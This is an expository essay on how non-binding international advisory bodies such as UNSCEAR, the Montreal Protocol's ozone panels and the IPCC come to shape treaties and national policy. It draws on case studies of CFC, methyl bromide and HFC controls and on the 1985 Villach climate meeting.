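# How consultative international bodies acquire real influence over state policy

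## What consultative bodies are and how their influence can be detected

A consultative body is an international body that may report, assess or recommend but cannot bind states. Some are standing committees of the United Nations, while others serve a single treaty or exist only long enough to write one report. Members may speak for governments or only for themselves. The best known consultative body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. A state can usually ignore such a body's recommendations without breaking any law. Binding rules come from treaties that states choose to join, from national legislatures, and from the few international bodies that states have formally empowered to bind them, such as the UN Security Council.

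Treaties and national laws have followed the reports of some consultative bodies, while governments have ignored those of others. A body can be said to have practical authority if states regularly act on its advice, or must publicly justify ignoring it, though no rule compels them to obey. The need to justify a rejection counts as influence because it makes the advice harder to reject, even if a minister rejects it anyway.

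The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is an early model. The General Assembly set it up in 1955 to evaluate the sources and effects of radiation, but gave it no power to set safety standards. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes UNSCEAR as a template for later panels and argues that leaving regulation to others helped it keep governments' trust during a period of geopolitical tension.

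Most consultative bodies work by producing assessments, which are organised reviews of existing knowledge published for decision makers to use. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, add that the result must be public, which excludes technical advice a ministry receives in private, and that an outsider should be able to tell fairly easily who took part, who issued the result and what the products were. By their count, experts completed two or three global assessments a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. By 2003, large assessments were under way on at least a dozen issues. These assessments take a great deal of scientists' time, so it is reasonable to ask whether they change anything.

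### Three routes from advice to policy

Advice that binds nobody can still reach policy in at least three ways.

- **Agenda-setting** means getting governments to treat a matter as a problem that needs a decision. In Wendy Torrance's account, one of the case studies that Clark and colleagues collected, a 1985 assessment at Villach in Austria transformed the politics of climate change after earlier assessments had failed to.
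- **Authoritative consensus** means settling the facts well enough that governments can stop disputing them and bargain over what to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *UNSCEAR: Still Hot on Radiation's Trail*, credits the committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 with laying the scientific grounds for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.
- **Linkage** is a rule or timetable that feeds a body's advice into a binding decision made by others. Under several fisheries agreements, for example, a scientific committee recommends catch quotas to the member states, which then decide.

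A single body can use more than one of these, and some are easier to observe than others. Linkage leaves the best records, because the advice and the decision are recorded together and anyone can compare the two numbers. It guarantees only that decision-makers consider the advice. Agenda-setting is much harder to trace, because it happens early, often years before any law, and mainly changes what officials think they should discuss.

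Clark and colleagues first defined influence as getting governments and other actors to adopt policies and behaviour that they would not otherwise have adopted. Because earlier research had shown that looking only at policy would miss much of what assessments do, they widened the definition to include changes in who takes part in a debate, what they believe, what they want and which institutions constrain them. The wider definition is sensible, but it makes influence easier to find because more kinds of change count. Practical authority is a stricter test because it depends on what states do.

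### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Clark and colleagues initially expected the content of reports, and the ties between their writers and users, to explain most of the variation in influence. They were especially interested in how institutions make an assessment scientifically believable. After a first round of case studies, they changed their minds on two points.

An assessment's influence seems to depend on more than its scientific quality. Potential users seem to judge it on salience, credibility and legitimacy. Salience is their belief that the advice bears on a decision they face, credibility that it is technically sound, and legitimacy that it was produced fairly and took account of their concerns. A technically flawless study of sea-level rise has little salience for an official whose next decision concerns school budgets, and it may have little legitimacy for a government whose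 scientists had no part in it.

These are judgments that users make about a report, so calling an assessment "credible" without saying to whom leaves out most of the information. The same report can succeed in one country and fail in another. Frank Biermann's chapter in the same volume starts from one such difference, that global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in developed countries.

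Advice appeared to have influence only if it reached a threshold on all three judgments, and even then not always. Strength on one judgment cannot make up for failure on another, so better science will not make a report influential if its readers consider it rigged. A government may also find the advice relevant, sound and fair, and still do nothing, perhaps because acting would cost too much.

The three also conflict with each other. If the organisers of a panel fill its twenty seats with the strongest researchers, credibility may rise, but most of the seats may go to a handful of rich countries and legitimacy may fall elsewhere. If they choose people whom governments already trust, some of the strongest researchers will be missing. Government approval of a panel's summary, which the climate panel requires line by line, raises a similar problem because it gives states a stake in the text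 but also a chance to soften it. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002), an earlier paper from the same research group, identifies what organisers can adjust to manage these tensions: rules about who participates, how the panel frames the problem, and what its work covers.

Clark and colleagues also came to see the report itself as the wrong thing to study in almost every case. They concluded that influence came from the longer process in which scientists, officials and other interested people gathered data, argued about it and learned from one another, both before and after publication. On this view, an official who has spent two years disputing the figures has often absorbed the main conclusions before the report comes out, and can defend them at home. Liliana Andonova's comparison of Poland and Bulgaria supports this. Actors in the two countries responded differently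 to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank, and she traces the difference to how the assessors had worked, from data collection to the final reports.

The process mattered less in at least one of the volume's cases. Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the political context changed, and less because the assessments themselves did. A body's designers cannot control the political context.

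The framework was developed to explore propositions rather than test hypotheses, and its cases were chosen accordingly, so "necessary but not sufficient" describes a pattern across some case studies, not a general law. The framework also risks circularity. If the only sign that ministers found a report salient is that they acted on it, salience cannot explain why they acted. The framework is therefore useful only where there is separate evidence of what users thought of the report, ideally from before the decision.

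### Why a government might listen, and why it might not

The framework describes what users must believe. It says less about why a state, with its own interests and its own experts, would let outsiders shape its policy at all. The best-known answer comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*. An epistemic community, in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share four things:

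- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project

The argument is that governments often face problems whose consequences they can only partly estimate, and where success depends on what other states do. A government may therefore not know what its own interests are. For example, it cannot tell whether banning a chemical would benefit it until someone explains what the chemical does. When a crisis or failed policy makes this lack of knowledge obvious, officials turn to specialists, who explain causes and likely effects and so narrow the range of options that look reasonable. Some specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Officials they have persuaded in one country then put pressure on other countries.

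An epistemic community is thus distinct from a consultative body, although its members may well sit on one. Haas also distinguishes it from a lobby, because its members would withdraw from the debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. He claims only that such communities' agreement has political effects, not that they are always right. Agreement does not always produce cooperation. In the case of international commodity agreements, the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt at coordination collapsed.

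Sceptics think this gives experts too much credit. A long tradition in international relations holds that governments distrust information from abroad because they assume other governments use it to gain an advantage, and that science has little independent effect once security or large sums of money are at stake. In this view, states use expert advice only when it suits their interests. Haas concedes that leaders may consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, to excuse a delay, or to have someone to blame later. But he adds that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes end up steering the policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

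Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, make the emphasis on interests testable by predicting a state's position in environmental negotiations from how vulnerable it is to the damage and how much it would cost to cut the pollution. States with high vulnerability and low costs should push for strict rules, states with low vulnerability and high costs should delay, and the rest should fall in between. The model leaves out expert advice, so if it predicted every state's position correctly, the influence of consultative bodies would explain little.

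Its predictions have a mixed record. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that they largely held for the ozone layer, but for acid rain they held well only for the states that pushed for regulation. On climate change, Ian Rowlands sorted 24 countries into three expected kinds of response, and 11 behaved as predicted. That is a weak result, since random guessing would get about eight right, though his measures of vulnerability and cost were rough.

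The paper that presents the model also concedes that vulnerability alone may not lead decision makers to act, and that they act when they have a scientifically informed perception of the risk. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. Its interest in clean air had presumably existed for some time before that. So part of the effect that the model attributes to interests may depend on science.

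This makes the two theories closer than they first appear. Haas grants that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve, and one study in his collection, on the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that expert agreement was possible only on issues removed from political conflict. The theories still differ on how much advice can influence policy, which probably varies by case. The sceptics' account seems more likely to hold when a state knows that a measure will place a large burden on it, while Haas's is more plausible when governments do not yet understand what is at stake for them.

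### The counterfactual problem

Choosing between these accounts in a real case requires knowing what states would have done without the advice, which nobody can observe. The dates of a report and the policies that follow it can easily mislead. Suppose that an international panel reports in 2010 that a flame retardant in mattresses damages the liver, and twenty countries ban it by 2013. The panel counts all twenty bans as successes in its annual review. But ministry files show that fourteen of the countries had already scheduled their bans in 2008, after a manufacturer brought out a cheaper substitute, so the report did not cause those bans. The panel can claim credit for at most the other six, and perhaps fewer if those countries were copying their neighbours.

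The IAEA gives UNSCEAR credit for the 1963 treaty, and this claim has the same weakness. Although the treaty followed the committee's second report, the Cuban missile crisis came between them, and the public was alarmed about fallout before the committee existed. The reports may well have mattered, but the dates alone do not show how much.

Observers can also overlook real influence. If a report stops a government from weakening a rule, the law stays the same and the influence leaves no visible trace.

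Haas calls the method for detecting experts' influence "straightforward but painstaking". He advises researchers to identify the experts and their beliefs, trace their contacts with decision makers over time, work out which credible alternatives were dropped because of them, and take rival explanations seriously. He also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing policy before, during and after their involvement. These methods don't provide certainty, but they can rule out the weakest claims that the experts did or did not have influence.

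In practice, four questions do most of the work, and they apply to a fisheries committee as well as to a climate panel:

1. **What did the body say?** The wording and the date both matter, since almost any policy can count as following vague advice.
2. **What did states do?** Laws, quotas and treaty amendments are better evidence than speeches that welcome a report.
3. **What would they probably have done anyway?** Earlier drafts, falling costs, public pressure and the behaviour of similar states without the advice all help here.
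4. **By which route did the advice work?** If nobody can trace agenda-setting, authoritative consensus or linkage between the report and the decision, the case for influence rests on timing.

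## The ozone panels and the tightening of the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, aerosol sprays and electronics manufacturing. They do not burn, are barely toxic and hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that, because CFCs are so stable, they would drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so losing it lets more radiation reach the ground and causes more skin cancer. Waiting for proof was risky because CFCs stay in the air for so long. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) cites an estimate that even if all emissions stopped immediately, the ozone loss would roughly double over the next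 decade or two, and recovery would then take 50 to 100 years.

Governments have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987), according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Expert panels advise the parties, the states that have joined the treaty, but cannot change its limits. The parties have nonetheless tightened those limits several times after the panels reported. This makes the panels a promising case for studying practical authority, although there are also some strong rival explanations for the tightening.

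### A decade of deadlock

The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, after consumers had already begun to avoid them. The ban covered about half of American CFC use, the half that was cheapest to replace. Further cuts meant changing refrigerators, foams and the cleaning of circuit boards, and so depended heavily on whether substitutes existed.

In 1979, two American studies tried to determine how far the United States could cut its CFC use, one by the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, and the other by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Parson (2002), in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, reports that both drew on surveys and interviews in industry, and that the academy's committee included a few industry experts. Expert opinion varied widely, yet Rand concluded that the country could cut its use by at most 25 per cent at any price,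 and the academy put the limit at 50 per cent. Both figures supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. People who wanted larger cuts could not rebut the figures because they lacked the companies' technical knowledge.

The 1979 studies' ceilings on how far the use of ozone-depleting chemicals could be cut turned out to be far too low. Within about 15 years of signing the treaty, countries had cut their use by 95 per cent. So the studies probably influenced policy by helping to block controls on the chemicals.

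DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and its British rival ICI stopped their research on substitutes in 1981, when substitutes looked expensive and some new results suggested smaller ozone losses. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which set up cooperation on research and monitoring but required no cuts in CFCs.

The science was also hard to use. Haas (1992) notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, but most computer models of the time included no more than about 150 of them. Forecasts also depended heavily on guesses about future CFC sales. The projected damage to public health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent.

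In 1985 NASA and other agencies pulled this work together in an international assessment, which the World Meteorological Organization published in three volumes the following year. Also in 1985, three British scientists reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Gareau thinks the discovery did much to move all sides towards precaution. Officially, though, the treaty's negotiators agreed not to consider it, since nobody had yet established the cause. They had model predictions instead, and in 1987 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a meeting of scientists to compare what the models predicted under different control strategies.

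Delegates finished the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original text (reproduced on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) required each party to cut its consumption of five CFCs to at most half the 1986 level. Parties would first freeze consumption, then cut it by 20 per cent in 1993 and by a further 30 per cent in 1998. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years. Parties also agreed to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

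It is unclear how much of this came from the 1985 assessment. The assessment probably made the danger harder to deny, but a cut of exactly half looks like a compromise. Gareau cites Parson's earlier judgement that bargaining rather than science determined what governments adopted in Montreal.

On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had convened, published findings that raised serious doubts about whether the Montreal Protocol's compromise cuts would protect the ozone layer. DuPont announced the same month that it supported a complete phase-out of CFC production. The protocol already allowed governments to tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty.

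### How a panel's finding becomes a binding limit

The procedure connects two articles of the treaty. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, using an assessment of the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. Article 2(9) lets them change the limits on the basis of those assessments. Such a change is an adjustment, and it goes through four steps:

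1. Expert panels review the evidence and report to the parties.
2. The secretariat sends any proposal for a tighter limit to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If every attempt fails, Article 2(9)(c) allows a two-thirds majority of those present and voting to adopt the change as a last resort.
4. The UN notifies all parties of the decision. Under Article 2(9)(d), the new limit binds every one of them, normally from six months after the notice.

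Even a party that voted against an adjustment has to comply with it. States can usually avoid a new treaty obligation by declining to ratify it, but a state that joins the Montreal Protocol gives up that option for adjustments.

The voting rule therefore matters a lot. Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest consumers great weight. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among all other parties, so neither group can impose a limit on the other.

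Adjustments work only for chemicals that the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Adjustments are also much faster. The parties adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. Ten years after the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026).

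The first panels had to fit their work to this procedure. Organisers assembled them somewhat hastily in late 1988, and the first Meeting of the Parties, in Helsinki in 1989, formally established four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, economics and technology. Their terms of reference, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, required each report ten months before the second Meeting of the Parties, where governments would review the limits. A working group of the parties would merge the four reports and draft recommendations, and the secretariat would send out the result at least eight months before the meeting. Since proposals had to go out six months before the meeting, governments had about two months to turn the advice into a proposed limit. This is a fairly pure case of linkage, because the parties could reject the advice but could not easily avoid discussing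 it.

### From London to Copenhagen

In 1989 the technology panel reported that countries could cut their use of the five controlled CFCs by over 95 per cent by 2000 with existing technology, and could probably eliminate the rest by then with further advances. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* recounts that a synthesis of the panels' findings then called a complete and timely phase-out "of paramount importance", and that in London in June 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out of the five CFCs by 2000. Their decision cites the Article 6 assessments as its basis.

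The following year the panel reported that CFC consumption would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of the London schedule. It also thought countries could eliminate virtually all CFC use between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the end date for most CFCs forward to 1996. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties and took effect the following September.

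The London end date would probably have been much the same without the panels. The European Community decided in March 1989 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush announced the same goal a day later, provided that safe substitutes were available. Both announcements came before the Helsinki meeting formally established the panels. At London, governments still disagreed over whether to finish in 1997, as the Community wanted, or in 2000, as the United States and Japan preferred, and they settled on 2000. Falkner attributes this split largely to companies. The German producer Hoechst had said it was ready to stop early, while DuPont doubted that it could do so by 1997.

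The panel may have made more difference to the decision on methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent that the 1987 treaty did not cover. Chemical companies lobbied in London to keep it out, but the parties added it. The panel had concluded that users could eliminate 90 to 95 per cent of ozone-depleting solvents by 2000, and electronics firms were already switching to other methods.

Copenhagen is better evidence of influence. The panel gave earlier dates than governments had agreed, and the parties then chose a date within its range with relatively little controversy. But other factors also favored earlier dates. Scientists were reporting unprecedented ozone losses in those years, and the political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Falkner, names these observations and the rapid progress on alternatives as the two main causes of the revisions.

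The parties sometimes went further than their advisers. In 1989 the experts on halons, which are fire-extinguishing chemicals, could not agree on a full phase-out and suggested a 60 per cent cut. The parties later agreed to phase out halons by 1994, two years before most CFCs. This was possible because users could manage without new production if they stopped wasting the large stocks that already existed.

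The panel also advised delay in at least one case. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are substitutes for CFCs that still damage ozone, though much less. In 1995 the panel reported that a phase-out by 2015 was technically feasible but would cost too much, because refrigeration and air conditioning equipment would last well beyond that date. The parties, meeting in Vienna, settled on 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment. Environmental groups complained that the decision reflected what industry needed. Governments may find it easier to trust a panel that sometimes recommends going slower, but such a recommendation could also be a sign that companies had too much say in the panel's advice.

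### Inside the technology panel

The technology panel's organisers quickly realised that private companies held most of the knowledge they needed. Rand and the National Academy of Sciences had also relied on companies for information ten years earlier, with very different results. How the panel used its industry experts may help explain the difference.

The technology panel divided its work by type of use, with separate groups for refrigeration and air conditioning, foams, solvents, aerosols, and halons. Each group judged whether specific techniques could replace the chemicals in uses such as cleaning circuit boards. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals, and others came from industry associations, governments, universities and campaign groups. The organisers at first excluded experts from CFC producers, because negotiators distrusted those firms after years of obstruction,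 but admitted them in 1990 after completing the first assessment. The panels could choose their own members and write their own reports, with little political oversight.

Asking regulated companies to advise on their own regulation is risky. The panel protected itself mainly by choosing members who understood the same technology but had different interests. For example, if an engineer from a chemical company told the refrigeration group that a new coolant would be ready for every household refrigerator in two years, an engineer from a refrigerator manufacturer would want to see test results, because the manufacturer would bear the cost if the claim were wrong. An engineer whose firm was developing a different coolant would also want to see them, and both would know enough to notice a weak answer.

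Companies sent good people because the groups brought together more expertise than even the largest firm had, offered protection from antitrust law, and helped members learn which replacements were likely to sell. The engineers got to work with leading specialists whom they would normally have met only as competitors. Many went back to their industries and urged others to switch. Unlike people assessing the atmosphere, those assessing technology can thus change what they are assessing. Parson reports that companies' reductions stayed consistently ahead of the legal requirements.

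He attributes the panel's success to three conditions:

1. The problems were difficult enough for firms to need outside help, and specific enough for a technical group to make real progress on them.
2. The organisers could find members with overlapping expertise but conflicting material interests, so that members would expose each other's biased claims.
3. Members had private interests strong enough to make them take part, but not so strong that they spent their time manoeuvring for advantage.

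The most important private interest was the need to comply with regulation. The panel started work soon after governments had agreed to halve CFC use, and companies expected further cuts. When participants believed they could block new controls, they put little serious effort into the panel, and its reports were technically weak. Members also became reluctant to share what they knew when a judgement could bring a particular firm large gains or losses.

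The panel did not exist in 1987, so it cannot explain the first binding cuts, and according to Parson it would have struggled without them. The case is therefore evidence that advisers can help states tighten a rule they have already accepted, but not that advisers can persuade states to accept one in the first place, which is probably harder.

Parson wrote his article partly to criticise the IPCC. He thought highly of its reviews of atmospheric science but not of its Working Group III, which assesses ways to reduce emissions. That group organised its chapters around broad issues instead of particular industries. Its authors came mainly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups, and company experts hardly took part. Long rounds of review and line-by-line government approval of the summaries slowed the work. In his view, the group's reports up to 2001 neither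 gave policymakers useful guidance nor helped anyone cut emissions. He proposed separate groups for manageable parts of the problem, such as steelmaking or household appliances, probably outside the IPCC.

Some of this contrast seems to come from the subject rather than from how the IPCC worked. Greenhouse gases come from a far wider range of activities than CFCs did, as Parson acknowledges. In 2002, emitting them was still free in most of the industrialised world, so companies had no deadline to meet and little reason to send their best engineers. Copying the ozone panel's procedures would not have changed that, but Parson thought even a modest price on emissions might get companies involved.

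### Scientists, companies and costs

Haas argues that experts were central to the whole process. In his account, an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Its members persuaded some decision makers individually and gained control of some of the channels through which governments made decisions. Their most important success was influencing the US government and DuPont, because once those two had changed position, every other government and company faced a different situation. Haas based this on more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990, and on files from UNEP and the US State Department. The interviews are valuable because they took place close to the events, though people who have just helped bring about a famous treaty may overestimate their own part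 in it.

DuPont's reversal in March 1988 is a good test because it came soon after the Ozone Trends Panel's findings. DuPont's managers later said that the growing scientific evidence had led them to change position, which supports Haas. Falkner accepts that the findings mattered but doubts that they fully explain the reversal. The scientists had not conclusively proved that CFCs were destroying ozone or called for any particular policy. Most industries that used CFCs continued to defend the 1987 limits.

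DuPont was in a better position to change than they were. CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987, at below-average profit margins. It had spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s and had resumed in 1986, so it could hope to lead the market for replacements. By supporting a phase-out early, it could also expect more influence over how governments designed one.

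I think both accounts are needed here.

The Ozone Trends Panel's new findings can explain why DuPont acted in March 1988, but the company's finances cannot, because they were much the same in February. The findings cannot explain why DuPont acted when most CFC users did not, since everyone could read them. The panel belonged to NASA, so its effect on DuPont cannot be credited to the treaty's own panels.

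Falkner argues more broadly that companies decided which substitutes to develop, and so shaped what governments believed was possible. When European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons in the late 1980s, tougher limits began to look realistic. Refrigeration companies waited for the chemical industry to supply a replacement, which slowed the phase-out of HCFCs. Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves. Some producers moved faster than governments wanted. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but the US government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million American cars had air conditioners that relied on them.

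The technology panel may well have mostly confirmed what people in the industry already knew, as this view holds, but governments did not necessarily know it. In 1979 advocates of deeper cuts had no authoritative way to challenge the industry's claims. Ten years later the parties had a panel that could tell them which claims were wrong.

Cost also influenced the American position. Gareau, drawing on work by the economist Stephen DeCanio, argues that the United States took the lead only after the Reagan administration calculated that the benefits of regulation exceeded the costs. This fits the interest-based model of Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, which predicted states' positions on ozone fairly well. However, officials could estimate the benefits only with models that linked CFC emissions to ozone loss and ozone loss to illness. If scientists had continued to predict small losses, as some did in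 the early 1980s, the same calculation might have favoured doing nothing.

### Methyl bromide under the same rules

The history of methyl bromide suggests that the procedure worked less well for some chemicals than for others, and so was not the only source of the panels' influence. Farmers use this chemical to sterilise soil before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and about half of that went to tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California.

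The scientific case for acting quickly was strong. Under certain conditions, each 10 per cent cut in methyl bromide emissions could do as much for the ozone layer as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years. But the technology panel's methyl bromide committee, which had 65 members in 1994, could not agree on what was feasible. Its members included producers of methyl bromide that had no alternatives to sell. When the committee reported in 1994 that less than 10 per cent of uses lacked an alternative, manufacturers and many users attacked the report. A year later most members thought that a 50 per cent cut by 2001 was feasible. Of the rest, some thought that all use could end by then, and others thought that a cut of only a few per cent was possible.

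In 1997 the parties set 2005 as the end date for industrialised countries to phase out methyl bromide. According to the United Nations, the 1997 adjustments took effect through the usual six-month procedure. However, the parties had also created an exemption for "critical uses", with a much looser test than the one for CFCs. A CFC use had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, while for methyl bromide it was enough for the government requesting the exemption to find that going without the chemical would cause a significant market disruption.

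The committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of methyl bromide uses, and in 2003 that they were technically and economically viable for strawberries and tomatoes. The United States disagreed, relying on studies of particular growing sites and on estimates of market disruption by researchers at the University of California, Davis, whose work the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund. At the 2003 Meeting of the Parties, an American delegate warned that refusing the country an exemption "could shatter the fragile coalition" that supported international cooperation at home, which Gareau interprets as a threat to leave the treaty. The parties reluctantly allowed the United States almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, when the phase-out should have been complete. By 2009 it held over 90 per cent of exemptions worldwide.

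This is roughly what Parson's conditions predict. The producers had nothing to gain from a faster phase-out, and American growers feared losing sales to foreign competitors. The exemption also gave both groups a realistic chance of avoiding the rule, so they had little reason to help the committee find alternatives.

The comparison with CFCs is imperfect. By 1997 scientists had lowered their estimate of how much ozone methyl bromide destroys, from 0.7 to 0.4 times as much as the same amount of a standard CFC, which gave its defenders a better argument than CFC producers had in 1990. The United States also had to apply for exemptions and defend them to the other parties, and its exemptions fell to a little over 5,000 tonnes by 2007. Although the committee lost the argument over 2005, it kept some practical authority because it could still force a government to justify itself.

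### Kigali and the panels in 2026

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate. In 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase these down as well. Ratification was slow, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites projections that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

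The panels' recent advice has had mixed results. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they had to decide how much to put into the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026) reports. The parties agreed on $695 million, about 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. In July, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they had noted that much of the nearly $1 billion from the previous round remained unspent and that the estimates needed to be more accurate.

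The panels also told the November meeting that atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, still did not match the emissions that countries report. The parties encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis. They may have been cautious because the discrepancy raises questions about whether particular countries are reporting accurately, which is more awkward than a finding about what technology can do.

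The panels are due to finish their tenth full assessment at the end of 2026, and the parties will review it in 2027. Few of the scientists come from developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) counts six people from these countries among the 66 at the science panel's review meeting, compared with nine of the technology panel's 19 members. This could become a legitimacy problem, since developing countries now have to do much of the remaining work.

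The parties are also looking for ways to save money, even though they are phasing out HCFCs and phasing down HFCs at the same time, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) points out. One option the secretariat described in July was to hold the Meeting of the Parties every two years instead of every year, and possibly to reduce the panels' progress reports from one a year to one every four years. Meeting less often would weaken the connection between advice and decisions, because the parties can adjust a limit only when they meet. The option would also save relatively little on the panels, whose meetings accounted for 4 to 6 per cent of the treaty's trust fund costs between 2022 and 2025.

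In November the parties agreed on smaller changes. They will try shortening their working group's 2027 meeting from the usual five days to four, and the technology panel will present its progress report online. The methyl bromide and foams committees will report only every two years, unless the parties need something sooner.

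## How the climate panel shaped treaties, targets and national laws

The IPCC is further from binding decisions than the ozone panels are, because no treaty lets governments turn its findings into limits that bind every party. The panel also describes what would follow from different choices but does not recommend policies. Even so, figures from its reports now appear in treaty decisions, national laws and court judgments. Some of these figures are easy to trace from report to law, but in other cases governments had largely made up their minds before the panel reported.

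### Why Villach succeeded where earlier meetings had not

Scientists assessed climate change for years before governments paid much attention. The first World Climate Conference, in 1979, asked for more research. A 1980 meeting in Villach, organised by UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions, concluded that it was too early to plan for managing carbon dioxide. In October 1985 the same organisations brought 89 scientists from 29 countries to Villach. This time the participants urged governments to take warming into account in their policies, and asked the organisers to consider a global convention if necessary.

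Better science does not seem to be the explanation. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997), apparently an early version of Torrance's case study, finds little difference between the 1985 findings and earlier ones. The participants expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range that an American panel had given in 1979. The background report for the meeting projected a somewhat slower rise in carbon dioxide than the 1980 assessment had.

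The main changes were in who attended and what they thought was possible. The meeting paid a lot of attention to other greenhouse gases, such as methane and CFCs. Counting these along with carbon dioxide brought the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide forward to about 2030, within the lifetimes of many of those present. Climate specialists already knew this, and a 1983 American study that covered the other gases had still advised against limiting emissions. But it surprised the many engineers, biologists and other scientists from outside the field who attended. Some of them worked for governments that were planning dams and farms on the assumption that the future climate would resemble the past.

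Participants at the Villach conference were unusually free to draw political conclusions because they attended as individuals and the organisers asked them to set national viewpoints aside. Governments had also adopted the Vienna Convention on ozone in March 1985, which made a climate treaty look achievable. Thomas Malone, an American scientist, had told Congress in 1984 that the evidence called for "caution not panic". At Villach he announced that he had changed his mind and that work on a convention should start.

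The organisers of the Villach meeting did little to publicise its results, which reached politicians by other routes. The Brundtland Commission, a UN body on environment and development, took its 1987 account of climate change almost entirely from Villach. Observers credit Gordon Goodman, who attended the meeting, with drafting it. Scientists from the Villach group also ran two workshops in 1987 that informed a large conference in Toronto in June 1988. Delegates there called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Workshop participants had calculated that keeping warming to 0.1°C per decade could require a cut of up to 66 per cent. Accounts differ on the origin of the 20 per cent target, but it owed more to campaigners, energy specialists and political compromise than to the climate scientists.

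The documents show fairly clearly that Villach influenced Brundtland and the Toronto conference. It is much less clear how much attention politicians would have paid without the ozone treaty or the American heatwave of June 1988, which brought many journalists to Toronto. Franz suggests that some of the forces that shaped Villach's conclusions may also have put climate change on the political agenda directly.

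### A panel that governments would own

After Villach, the three organisations set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and nominated two experts each. The group had few links to governments and, according to the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who was a member, "no money and no muscle". Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wrote to the US Secretary of State in the hope of repeating the ozone negotiations (Provost 2019, *Rigorous and Relevant*). In response, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported a convention, but the Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report.

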